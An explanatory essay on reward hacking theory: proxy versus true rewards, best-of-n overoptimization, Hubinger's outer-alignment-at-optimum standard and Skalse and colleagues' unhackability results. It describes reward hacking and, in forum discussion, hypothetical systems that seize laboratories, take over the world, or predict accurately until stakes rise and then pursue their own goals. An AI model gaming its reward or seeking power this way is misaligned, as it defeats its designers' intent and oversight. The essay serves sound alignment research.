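# Is reward alignment a property of the reward, or of the reward and its optimizer?

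## Rewards, optimizers and the question

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to what a system does, and a training procedure adjusts the system's behaviour to raise those scores. People call a reward function aligned when pursuing it produces the behaviour the designer intended, and misaligned otherwise. In the usual example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hit the same three targets repeatedly, and outscored human players by 20 percent on average without finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Either better rewards or different training on much the same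 rewards could explain such a drop.

People usually treat alignment as a property of the reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), for example, calls a reward "human-aligned" if it faithfully reflects intended preferences over trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions). This definition doesn't mention a training procedure. But according to the same paper, the purpose of such a reward is to obtain good behaviour, and a reward function produces no behaviour until some procedure optimizes it.

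### Policies, returns and visit counts

The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an environment that an agent interacts with one step at a time. It has a set of states and a set of actions. Each state s and action a has a reward R(s,a) and a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A full description also needs a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

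A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state can be a prompt and the action a whole response. The return of one run is the reward at the first step, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. The expected return J(π) averages this sum over the randomness in the environment and the policy. Belomestny and colleagues note that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the present state, even when policies are allowed to remember earlier states.

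Expected return has a second form, on which much of the theory of misaligned rewards depends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the visit count F(s,a) of a policy as the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, where a visit at time t counts for γᵗ instead of 1. With P for probability, Σₜ for a sum over time steps and Σₛₐ for a sum over all pairs of state and action:

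J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · R(s,a)

= Σₛₐ R(s,a) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

= Σₛₐ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

The first line writes the average of a sum as a sum of averages. The second changes the order of summation, which is possible because R(s,a) does not depend on the time step. The visit count remains on the right, so expected return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it.

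Suppose a machine has one state and two actions, working (reward 1) and idling (reward 0.2), and γ is 0.9. The discounted visit counts add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that works 70 percent of the time has counts of 7 and 3, so its expected return is 7 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 7.6. If the designer raises the reward for idling to 0.5, the same policy's return rises to 8.5, but the counts stay at 7 and 3 because the policy and the environment determine them, and the reward function only supplies their weights.

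This makes expected return linear in the visit counts. If one policy's counts lie halfway between those of two others, then under every reward function its return is halfway between theirs. Such a policy exists for any two policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states that the visit counts of all policies together form the smallest convex polytope (a solid with flat faces and no dents) that contains the counts of every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Two reward functions on one environment therefore share the same solid, but return may increase in different directions across it.

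*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) recovers behaviour from counts by dividing each action's count in a state by the total count for that state, which gives the action's probability. The paper also shows that some goals, such as spreading visits as evenly as possible, are not linear in the counts, and that in some cases no fixed reward R(s,a) has exactly the desired policies as its best ones. Speaking of a "true reward" therefore assumes that the designer's wishes fit this form.

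### True reward, proxy reward and optimizer

The true reward scores behaviour as the designer wants it scored, and the proxy reward is the function that a procedure actually optimizes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe proxies as the computable signals available during alignment, such as a trained reward model's scores, and true rewards as the often hidden quality of the output. Because experimenters can't observe that quality directly, they commonly substitute a fixed "gold" function for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a gold-standard reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a model with 70 billion parameters as the gold function and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion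 parameters on its preferences. This makes the gap between proxy and true reward measurable, but only when the true reward is taken to be the gold function that the experimenters chose.

An optimizer is any procedure that turns a reward into a policy, such as planning with full knowledge of the environment, running a reinforcement learning algorithm with particular settings, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for a search that tends towards policies with higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches the highest-scoring one. The optimum is the highest-scoring policy within a policy set, the collection of policies under consideration. This set may contain every possible policy or only those that a particular agent can represent or reach.

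*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an optimizer as a map that takes an amount of optimizing power, a target function and a starting distribution over outcomes, and returns a new distribution. At zero power, the distribution stays the same. As power grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on outcomes that maximize the target. Many procedures satisfy these conditions, and they may reach that limit in quite different ways.

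Optimization strength is how hard a procedure optimizes the proxy. For sampling, the number of samples is a natural measure. Karwowski and colleagues use a number that rises as they weaken a bonus for random behaviour. Aouad and colleagues set a limit on KL divergence, which measures how far a new policy has moved from the starting one. KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its old one. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that used to be rare.

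### Four answers

A small example shows what these terms do together. Suppose that a language model can give only four answers to a certain prompt.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.199 |
| D | −10 | 3 | 0.001 |

This is a Markov decision process with one state and one step, so the visit count of an answer is its probability. The proxy matches the true reward on the three answers that make up 99.9 percent of what the model produces. Answer D might be a response that the reward model scores very highly but that does serious damage.

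The optimizer is best-of-n sampling: draw n answers independently from the model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each result. The best of n draws scores no higher than B, say, only if all n draws are A or B, and the chance of that is 0.8ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n draws are A leaves the probability that the procedure returns B. The same reasoning covers every answer:

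- A: 0.5ⁿ
- B: 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ
- C: 0.999ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ
- D: 1 − 0.999ⁿ

Multiplying each probability by the true reward and adding up gives

mean true reward = (0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + 2(0.999ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ) − 10(1 − 0.999ⁿ) = −10 + 12 · 0.999ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

With the proxy rewards instead, the sum is 3 − 0.999ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. For n = 13, the three powers are about 0.98708, 0.05498 and 0.00012, so the mean true reward is −10 + 11.84493 − 0.05498 − 0.00012, or about 1.79.

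| n | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.48 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 0.86 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | −5.59 | 0.632 |
| optimum | 3 | −10 | 1 |

The proxy reward rises throughout the table, while the true reward rises and then collapses. Each additional draw can replace an A or B with something better. The expected gain from this is large at first but shrinks quickly, because a C has almost certainly turned up after a dozen draws. Each draw also adds about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding D, which lowers the true reward by 12 points whenever it displaces C. Going from 12 draws to 13, the expected gain is about 0.0139 and the expected loss 0.0119. From 13 to 14, the gain falls to 0.0111 while the loss barely changes, so the true reward peaks at 13 draws. Khalaf and colleagues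 call such a turning point the hacking threshold. From 116 draws onwards, the result is worse than not optimizing at all.

The best policy on this path has a KL divergence of about 1.38 nats from the starting model, compared with 6.91 nats for the optimum. (A common formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.64 for n = 13. Many papers treated it as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.) No finite n reaches the optimum, but a planner that could read the proxy column would reach it in one step.

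### The question

Is this reward misaligned, or misaligned only for some optimizers?

There is a good case for calling the four-answer proxy misaligned without qualification. It gives the worst answer, D, the highest score, however many samples the optimizer draws. Drawing thirteen samples makes D about thirteen times as likely as before, though the improvement elsewhere happens to outweigh the damage. This view fits a definition from Cross and colleagues, who call a target function catastrophic if every optimizer, from every starting distribution, drives true value to its minimum as optimizing power grows without limit. The proxy meets this definition because D alone has the highest proxy reward and also has the lowest true reward.

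However, a user who draws thirteen answers more than doubles the true reward with a function that the definition classifies as misaligned. If "misaligned" is meant to predict what happens when somebody uses the reward, it is wrong for that user. Going to the limit does not always settle the question either. Cross and colleagues point out that a function can lower human value under some optimizers and raise it under others. This can happen when two outcomes tie for the highest proxy reward but differ in true reward, so the result depends on how the procedure breaks the tie.

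This disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what someone needs to examine before approving a reward function for training. If alignment is a property of the reward, examining the function, the designer's wishes and the environment is enough. If it is a property of the reward and its optimizer together, the approval also has to specify the optimization procedure and its strength, and it may no longer hold if a stronger procedure is used.

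"Aligned" may also describe the training process or the trained model, and arguments about rewards go wrong when people confuse these uses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes the loss function used to train a model (the counterpart of a reward, with the sign reversed) from the objective that the model learns to follow internally. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the loss function to human goals, while inner alignment concerns whether the learned objective matches the loss function. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a summary of an essay by Alex Turner, breaks a common strategy into steps: capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI with it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner objects that every step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. The steps still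 show where something can go wrong, and a poor training process can produce a bad model even when the reward is perfect.

The question here concerns the reward. Best-of-n sampling makes this easy to see because the model's weights are the same at n = 13 and n = 1,000, and no learned objective enters the calculation. All the variation in the table comes from how strongly the procedure applies one fixed proxy. The combination of proxy, model and thirteen draws could be described as an aligned process built around a misaligned reward. That description is consistent, but it needs a standard for judging the reward apart from the process, and researchers disagree about what that standard should be.

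Every candidate standard compares the proxy with a true reward, so if the true reward of D were 3 instead of −10, the same proxy would be flawless. Every standard also presupposes an environment. The boat-race score went wrong because the targets on that course reappear after a hit. If they did not, circling in the lagoon would soon stop earning points. Skalse and colleagues accordingly define their central relation between two rewards relative to an environment and a policy set. Alignment is therefore already relative to what the designer wants and to the agent's environment, and the dispute is over whether it is also relative to the optimizer. The policy set is a borderline case, because it can describe either the task, as the behaviour open to any agent, or the optimizer, as the behaviour that one particular agent can find.

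## Judging a reward by its best policy

The simplest way to judge a reward without mentioning an optimizer is to ask where perfect optimization of it would lead. Evan Hubinger proposed a standard of this kind. The AI Alignment Forum post *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* restates it as follows: a loss function is "outer aligned at optimum" if all the models that perform optimally on it are aligned with human goals. Applying this to a reward means taking a set of policies, finding the highest expected return that any of them achieves, and inspecting every policy that achieves it. The reward fails if any of these optimal policies is bad. The test doesn't depend on how anyone would find these policies, or on whether anyone could.

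Hubinger considered two other standards first. The first requires the loss to equal the designer's goal U up to scale, so that L = −aU + b, which Hubinger thinks is nearly impossible to achieve. The second calls a loss aligned if training on it with a particular scheme produces a good model, but this doesn't evaluate the loss by itself. "Aligned" here means that the model is at least trying to do what people want, so a model that faithfully imitates well-meaning humans could qualify despite making honest mistakes.

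The four-answer proxy fails this test no matter how many answers the user draws. If D's proxy reward fell from 3 to 1.9, C would have the highest proxy reward and the proxy would pass.

### Ties

The word "all" in the definition matters. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) gives a formal counterpart. Let OPT(R) be the set of policies that are optimal under a reward R. A robot that maximizes R′ is exactly aligned with a human whose reward is R if OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R), meaning that every policy the robot might settle on is also one of the human's best. Requiring only that the two sets overlap would be too weak. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the human's favourite, so it would pass even though the robot could do anything. Less extreme rewards can have the same defect if the human's favourite policy ties for first place with one that the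 human would reject.

Ties for the highest proxy reward also separate this standard from the catastrophic target functions described in the previous section. Cross and colleagues prove that if a proxy is catastrophic, every outcome with the highest proxy value must be bad. Their proof uses an optimizer that can jump straight to any chosen top-scoring outcome. Hubinger's standard requires all the top outcomes to be good, so a proxy with both good and bad top outcomes fails the standard without being catastrophic. Suppose C and D both had a proxy reward of 3. Best-of-n sampling that keeps the first top-scoring answer would, with many draws, return C about 99.5 percent of the time, for a mean true reward of about 1.94. A planner that always preferred the later letter would return D, for a true reward of −10. Rejecting this proxy, as Hubinger's standard does, is a sensible precaution for a designer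 who doesn't know which optimizer people will use, but it is unnecessary if the designer knows they will use this kind of best-of-n sampling.

### Harm that the score does not register

A commenter on Hubinger's definition argued that no loss function can meet it. For any model that performs optimally, another model could give the same output for every input, but first hack the operating system or run computations that are immoral in themselves, such as simulations of suffering minds. The second model would have the same loss, so it would also be optimal, but nobody would call it aligned. The commenter later allowed a possible exception for losses that depend on something besides the output, for instance through a regularization term (an added penalty, often on a model's complexity).

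Hubinger replied that "output" should cover every channel through which a model can act, and that the ways of hacking a loss are part of that loss's specification. This makes the two models formally different, but a loss that scores only text still gives both the same score, so the designer has to add a penalty for whatever happens in the other channels.

Hubinger also agreed, when asked, that a loss is aligned at optimum only relative to some class of models, and admitted that the class of all functions was too large. The standard therefore does not depend on the loss alone. If the class excludes the hacking model because the hardware makes the hack impossible, the restriction comes from the environment. If it excludes the model because the chosen neural network can't represent it, the restriction comes from the training setup, and changing the network can reverse the verdict on the same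 loss.

### Is perfect prediction safe?

For some losses, people disagree about what the optimum is. In a review of proposals for safe AI, Hubinger judged that a system trained to imitate humans was probably aligned at optimum, but doubted that a system trained to make scientific predictions was. The doubt came from the universal prior, an idealized method that predicts from every computer program that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs might simulate worlds containing agents. These agents could work out that somebody was relying on their world for predictions, supply accurate ones until the stakes were high, and then give answers that served their own goals. A perfect predictor would therefore be dangerous if perfect prediction means using this prior.

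*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* answers that imitating a person is also prediction, namely of what the person would do, so the argument counts against both kinds of system or neither. The post concludes that it counts against neither. On a definition that Hubinger had given elsewhere, an optimal model has the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters, including those after deployment, so a predictor that gives up accuracy to gain power isn't optimal. According to the post, the real danger is a problem of inner alignment, because nobody can tell whether a model is optimal. A bad model can do well in every test and fail later. The post makes an exception for predictions that affect what they predict, since a model could then lower its loss by making the world more predictable.

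One commenter strongly agreed about the universal prior but still expected scientific systems to fail the standard, because if the loss amounts to "do the best possible science", the optimal system seizes computers and laboratories to do more science. The discussion then turned to a language model whose outputs influence the questions it receives later. If "optimal" means the lowest total loss over all time, the best model might take over the world and feed itself easy questions. If it means answering each question correctly as it comes, a takeover gains nothing. The post's writer preferred the second reading, believing that supervised learning selects for it. The commenter tentatively agreed about plain gradient descent but thought that an outer loop of tuning, in which engineers keep whichever training settings give the best results, could select for the first.

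Both used facts about training to decide which model was best, although the standard was supposed to leave training out. A reward in a fully specified Markov decision process does not have this problem, because the environment and the discount factor settle which policies are optimal. For reinforcement learning, Hubinger's restatement in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* therefore uses the optimal policy in the decision process that the model actually experiences. But Hubinger grants that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, in which case outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

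### What a reward can make optimal

Even when the environment is fully specified and the designer knows which policies are acceptable, there may be no reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In a grid world, for example, no such reward makes the four policies "always go left", "always go right", "always go up" and "always go down" strictly better than all others.

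Their smallest interesting case needs only two states, with actions 1 and 2 available in each. The designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. Call these policies 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones 11 and 22. To see the difficulty, let the agent alternate between the states whatever it does. Expected return is then one amount earned in the left state plus another earned in the right state, and therefore

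J(12) + J(21) = J(11) + J(22).

If 12 and 21 both achieve the highest possible return, the left side is twice that maximum. The right side can equal that only if 11 and 22 also achieve the maximum. So a reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes every policy optimal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that other formalisms can express this ordering, including reward machines, which let the reward depend on a limited memory of past events. Splitting the reward into several numbers also helps. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), any set of deterministic policies has a reward of this kind that characterizes it.

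Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets rose when the researchers required only that acceptable policies be near-optimal and better than the rest.

These results weaken Hubinger's standard less than they seem to. They concern rewards that make all the acceptable policies optimal and no others, while the standard requires only that no unacceptable policy be optimal. In the two-state example, a reward that favours action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right meets the standard because it makes 12 the only optimal policy. The same method works in any finite environment. We can choose one acceptable deterministic policy and give a reward of 1 for each action it would take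 and 0 for every other action. Any policy that departs from it in a state the agent reaches then gets less reward.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples remains, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses. Two policies may differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and then no reward can separate them. This is harmless until the environment changes and the agent reaches that state. The trick also requires the designer to know a good policy already. In practice, though, people usually turn to rewards when they can recognize a good result but don't know how to produce it.

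### How much a designer would have to specify

If we judge a reward by its best policy, the verdict depends on very few of the reward's values. Cross and colleagues give the example of two trains approaching a junction with four possible switch settings. The humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that copies the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is right about three of the four settings, yet it is catastrophic because its best policy causes the crash. In any finite world where people value no state at the maximum of 1, a proxy can be catastrophic while being wrong about only one state. If people do value some states at 1, and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of those states and one more. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but make no claim about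 how often training would produce them. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if they satisfy a strict enough accuracy condition.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and estimate how much information a safe proxy must contain. Their agent knows its environment and exactly maximizes a fixed proxy that scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. They compare its true reward with two reference levels. The "contemporary value" is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve if it is chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there. The "primordial value" is the best average true reward from perfectly optimizing a reward that carries no information about either. This can be much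 worse, because a superintelligent robot may rearrange the world to maximize a random function. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between these levels.

Their main theorem states that a proxy which keeps the agent at or above the threshold must satisfy

I ≥ (1/p) · KL(V†, q).

Here I is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. The number q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and the KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q. The factor 1/p appears because any single safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the proxy has to rank many safe outcomes above the dangerous ones.

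The size of the bound depends entirely on its inputs. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the KL term is about 2.33 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. But for a coding agent that runs software at a company, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

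The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be statistically independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no evidence about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into known groups, where outcomes in the same group share a reward and rewards are independent across groups. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, but only for environments that have no randomness and where all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. Another assumption is that what people value is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful because humans evolved to want what their surroundings offer, such as oxygen, an example from a later paper by the same researchers.

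That paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), raises a separate problem for any standard that compares behaviour with the best achievable. An agent that falls short of the best may still be better than no agent. Brown and colleagues' exact test fails a slightly inefficient robot as well as one that destroys a city. Marklund and colleagues instead measure how far an agent falls from a baseline, the value of the future if nobody deploys it, towards the value of a very simple future unrelated to human preferences. In a toy grid world these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that loses half the difference ends up at about 3.9. Hubinger's standard also needs a scale like this, because somebody has to decide which optimal policies are acceptable.

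### The case for leaving the optimizer out

Despite these difficulties, there are good reasons to want a standard that ignores the optimizer. One is that it helps the designer identify which part to repair. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger asks separately whether the loss is aligned at optimum, whether the trained model's apparent objective fits the loss, and whether the model pursues that objective competently in new situations. If even an optimal policy would misbehave, more thorough training on the same reward won't fix the problem, and the reward looks like the part to change.

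But a designer who finds a fault in the reward still has to choose how to fix the problem. The designer of the four-answer proxy can correct D's score or stop at thirteen draws, and stopping may be the only option if nobody has yet seen D. Hubinger's scheme allows for this, since solving every part is enough to produce an aligned model but may not be necessary. In the essay that CHAI summarizes, Turner rejects the division into parts.

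A stronger reason is that optimizers improve while the reward stays the same. A commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* describes a robot whose only objective is to beat a person at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, but a strong one might discover that it can drug its opponent's tea. Considering the best possible policy would reveal this flaw in the objective, while testing the weak robot would not. Hubinger adds that a loss often remains usable as machine learning advances, while particular network designs go out of date. If the loss is also aligned at optimum, the designer knows that optimizing it to the extreme won't break its connection with the real goal.

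This is a strong argument for examining the optimum of any reward that people will keep using with better optimizers. But it assumes the reward stays fixed, and designers can change it. Marklund and colleagues restrict their theorem to proxies that the designer specifies once, in advance, and recommend research on updating them continually. They also prove that limiting the optimizer can help. For any limit on how much information a proxy can carry, some proxy within that limit, optimized with some degree of restraint, does better on average than the contemporary value. The proof requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. When the conditions of both theorems hold and the information limit is low enough, some proxy is catastrophic under perfect optimization but useful under weak optimization.

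Finally, a standard that ignores the optimizer lets people compare rewards without training anything in some settings. Brown and colleagues show that if the human's and the robot's rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, the human can check the robot's reward with a single query for its weights, without computing the robot's optimal policy. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes the visit counts of the acceptable policies and of every policy that differs from one of them in a single action, then solves a system of linear constraints. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

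These methods need a human who can state the true reward or list the acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues' method also needs a complete description of the environment, and they prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. When a reward model scores free text, the designer has no formula for the true reward. The designer also has no list of all possible responses, so finding the highest-scoring one is itself an optimization problem. In practice the designer has to run an optimizer and inspect what it finds, and a stronger optimizer may find something worse.

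### Short of the optimum

The main objection to judging a reward by its best policy is that training rarely reaches that policy. Hubinger accepts that models will almost never reach perfect loss, and that a proxy which is sound at the optimum can still mislead before that point. We can show how badly by making two changes to the four-answer example. We lower D's proxy reward to 1.9, so that C has the highest proxy reward, and we swap the starting probabilities of C and D, so that the model gives D with probability 0.199 and C with probability 0.001. The proxy now passes Hubinger's test. With best-of-n sampling, the mean true reward is 2 − 12 · 0.999ⁿ + 11 · 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

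| n | Probability of D | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | −1.69 |
| 24 | 0.972 | −9.66 |
| 100 | 0.905 | −8.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | −2.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 1.92 |
| optimum | 0 | 2 |

Thirteen draws, the ideal number for the original proxy, now give −9.24, and a user has to draw at least 1,180 answers to do better than with no optimization. The new proxy passes the test even though it gives a moderate optimizer bad results, while the original failed despite giving good ones. This happens because the test depends only on which answer is ranked first, and the new proxy ranks D second.

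## Judging a reward by how it ranks all policies

The modified four-answer proxy would not pass a standard that covers the whole ranking. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the policy set contains a pair of policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. When J₁ is the true return and J₂ is the proxy return, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Both versions of the four-answer proxy are hackable. In the original, moving from C to D raises the proxy reward from 2 to 3 and lowers the true reward from 2 to −10. In the modified version, moving from B to D raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.9 and lowers the true reward from 1 to −10.

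The definition ignores ties, so if the proxy gives two policies the same return, the true reward may rank them either way. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore unhackable with respect to every other reward. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial on a policy set if every policy in the set has the same return, and they call two rewards equivalent if they put the policies in the same order, ties included. Two rewards are always unhackable if they are equivalent or if at least one is trivial, so the interesting question is whether any other pairs are unhackable.

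This standard isn't simply a stricter version of the best-policy test. A reward of zero everywhere ties all policies, so it passes this standard but fails the best-policy test. Unhackability also isn't transitive. Two rewards can each be unhackable with respect to a third and still be hackable with respect to each other, so a designer who approximates an approximation has to check the result against the original.

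### Covering every improvement step

Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path optimization takes through the policy set, because nobody can predict it well. Deep reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are far from optimal, its results vary from run to run, and better optimization can suddenly change the behaviour. They mention an agent in a simulated running task that discovered cartwheeling and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

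The definition therefore still involves the optimizer, because it covers every possible optimizer. If the proxy and true rewards rank two policies in opposite order, some conceivable procedure starts at one and moves to the other. This holds even if we consider only procedures that raise the proxy return at every step, since a single step from the policy with the lower proxy return to the other is such a procedure. If the rewards rank no two policies in opposite order, a designer can ignore the path that training took. Any final policy with a higher proxy return than the starting policy has a true return at least as high as the starting policy's.

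### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and the return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. The homeowner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. One proxy leaves out the kitchen, and another leaves out the bedroom and the kitchen.

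| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. To raise its proxy return, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. The most it can lose by doing so is the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room it gained. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic gains a point of proxy return and loses a point of true return.

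Even under the unhackable proxy, a robot that cleans all three rooms can skip the kitchen without lowering its proxy return, although its true return falls from 3 to 2. Both policies are optimal under the proxy, so the proxy fails Brown and colleagues' exact best-policy test.

A designer might also ignore small differences in value between rooms. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, since any two rooms together are worth more than any one room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, the details a designer leaves out must not add up to more than any detail the proxy includes. But Skalse and colleagues find no simple way to tell which details are safe to omit, and a designer apparently has to compare all the sets of rooms.

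Whether the proxy [1, 1, 0] is hackable also depends on whether the robot must follow a fixed list. Suppose it can instead toss a coin to choose between cleaning only the attic and cleaning nothing. This policy has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite order, so the proxy is now hackable, although neither reward has changed.

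### When the robot may do anything

A proxy that ranks individual answers correctly can still misrank policies that randomize among them. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so the proxy puts them in the right order. A policy that gives the third answer 40 percent of the time and the first answer otherwise has a true return of 1.2 and a proxy return of 0.8. Always giving the second answer has a return of 1 under both, so the proxy wrongly ranks it above the mixed policy. To rank all such mixtures correctly, the proxy must also get the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards right.

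Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any environment with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are non-trivial on the policy set and unhackable with respect to each other on it are also equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if any sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, the policies that give every action some chance in every state, so the theorem applies to it.

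The paper's abstract states the result more loosely, saying that two rewards can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent rewards, such as the true reward and its double. "Constant" also has to refer to the return. In the previous section's environment, where the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, a reward that is 1 in the left state and 0 in the right isn't a constant function, but every policy has the same return.

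The easiest proof allows policies to depend on the past. If two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial, some policy is best under both. It is a policy with the highest return under the second reward among those that are best under the first. If any other policy did better under the second reward, it would do worse under the first, and the rewards would be hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both.

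We can rescale both returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose a policy tosses a biased coin once, at the start, then follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. It scores λ under both rewards. Let any other policy score α under the first reward and β under the second. If α is less than β, we can pick a λ between them, and the coin-tossing policy then beats the other policy under the first reward but loses to it under the second, which contradicts unhackability. The same argument rules out α greater than β. Every policy therefore has the same rescaled score under both rewards, so the rewards are equivalent.

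A memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, generally can't behave like this coin-tosser. In a hallway, a policy that tosses a coin once between "always left" and "always right" keeps going in the chosen direction, while one that mixes their action probabilities chooses again at every step. But the visit counts of all policies form a convex set, so some memoryless policy has the same visit counts as the coin-tosser, and therefore the same returns. This extends the argument to the set of all memoryless policies, but not necessarily to smaller sets, which may not contain such a policy.

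For smaller sets, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that return is linear in the visit counts. They first show that an open set of policies corresponds to a region of visit counts with volume in every direction the counts can vary. Through any point in this region, each reward has a flat level surface of points with equal return. If the two rewards' surfaces cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where the true return is higher and the proxy return is lower than at the original point. Because the region has volume, it contains part of this wedge, and the two rewards rank a policy there and the policy at the original point in opposite orders. The level surfaces of unhackable rewards must therefore coincide.

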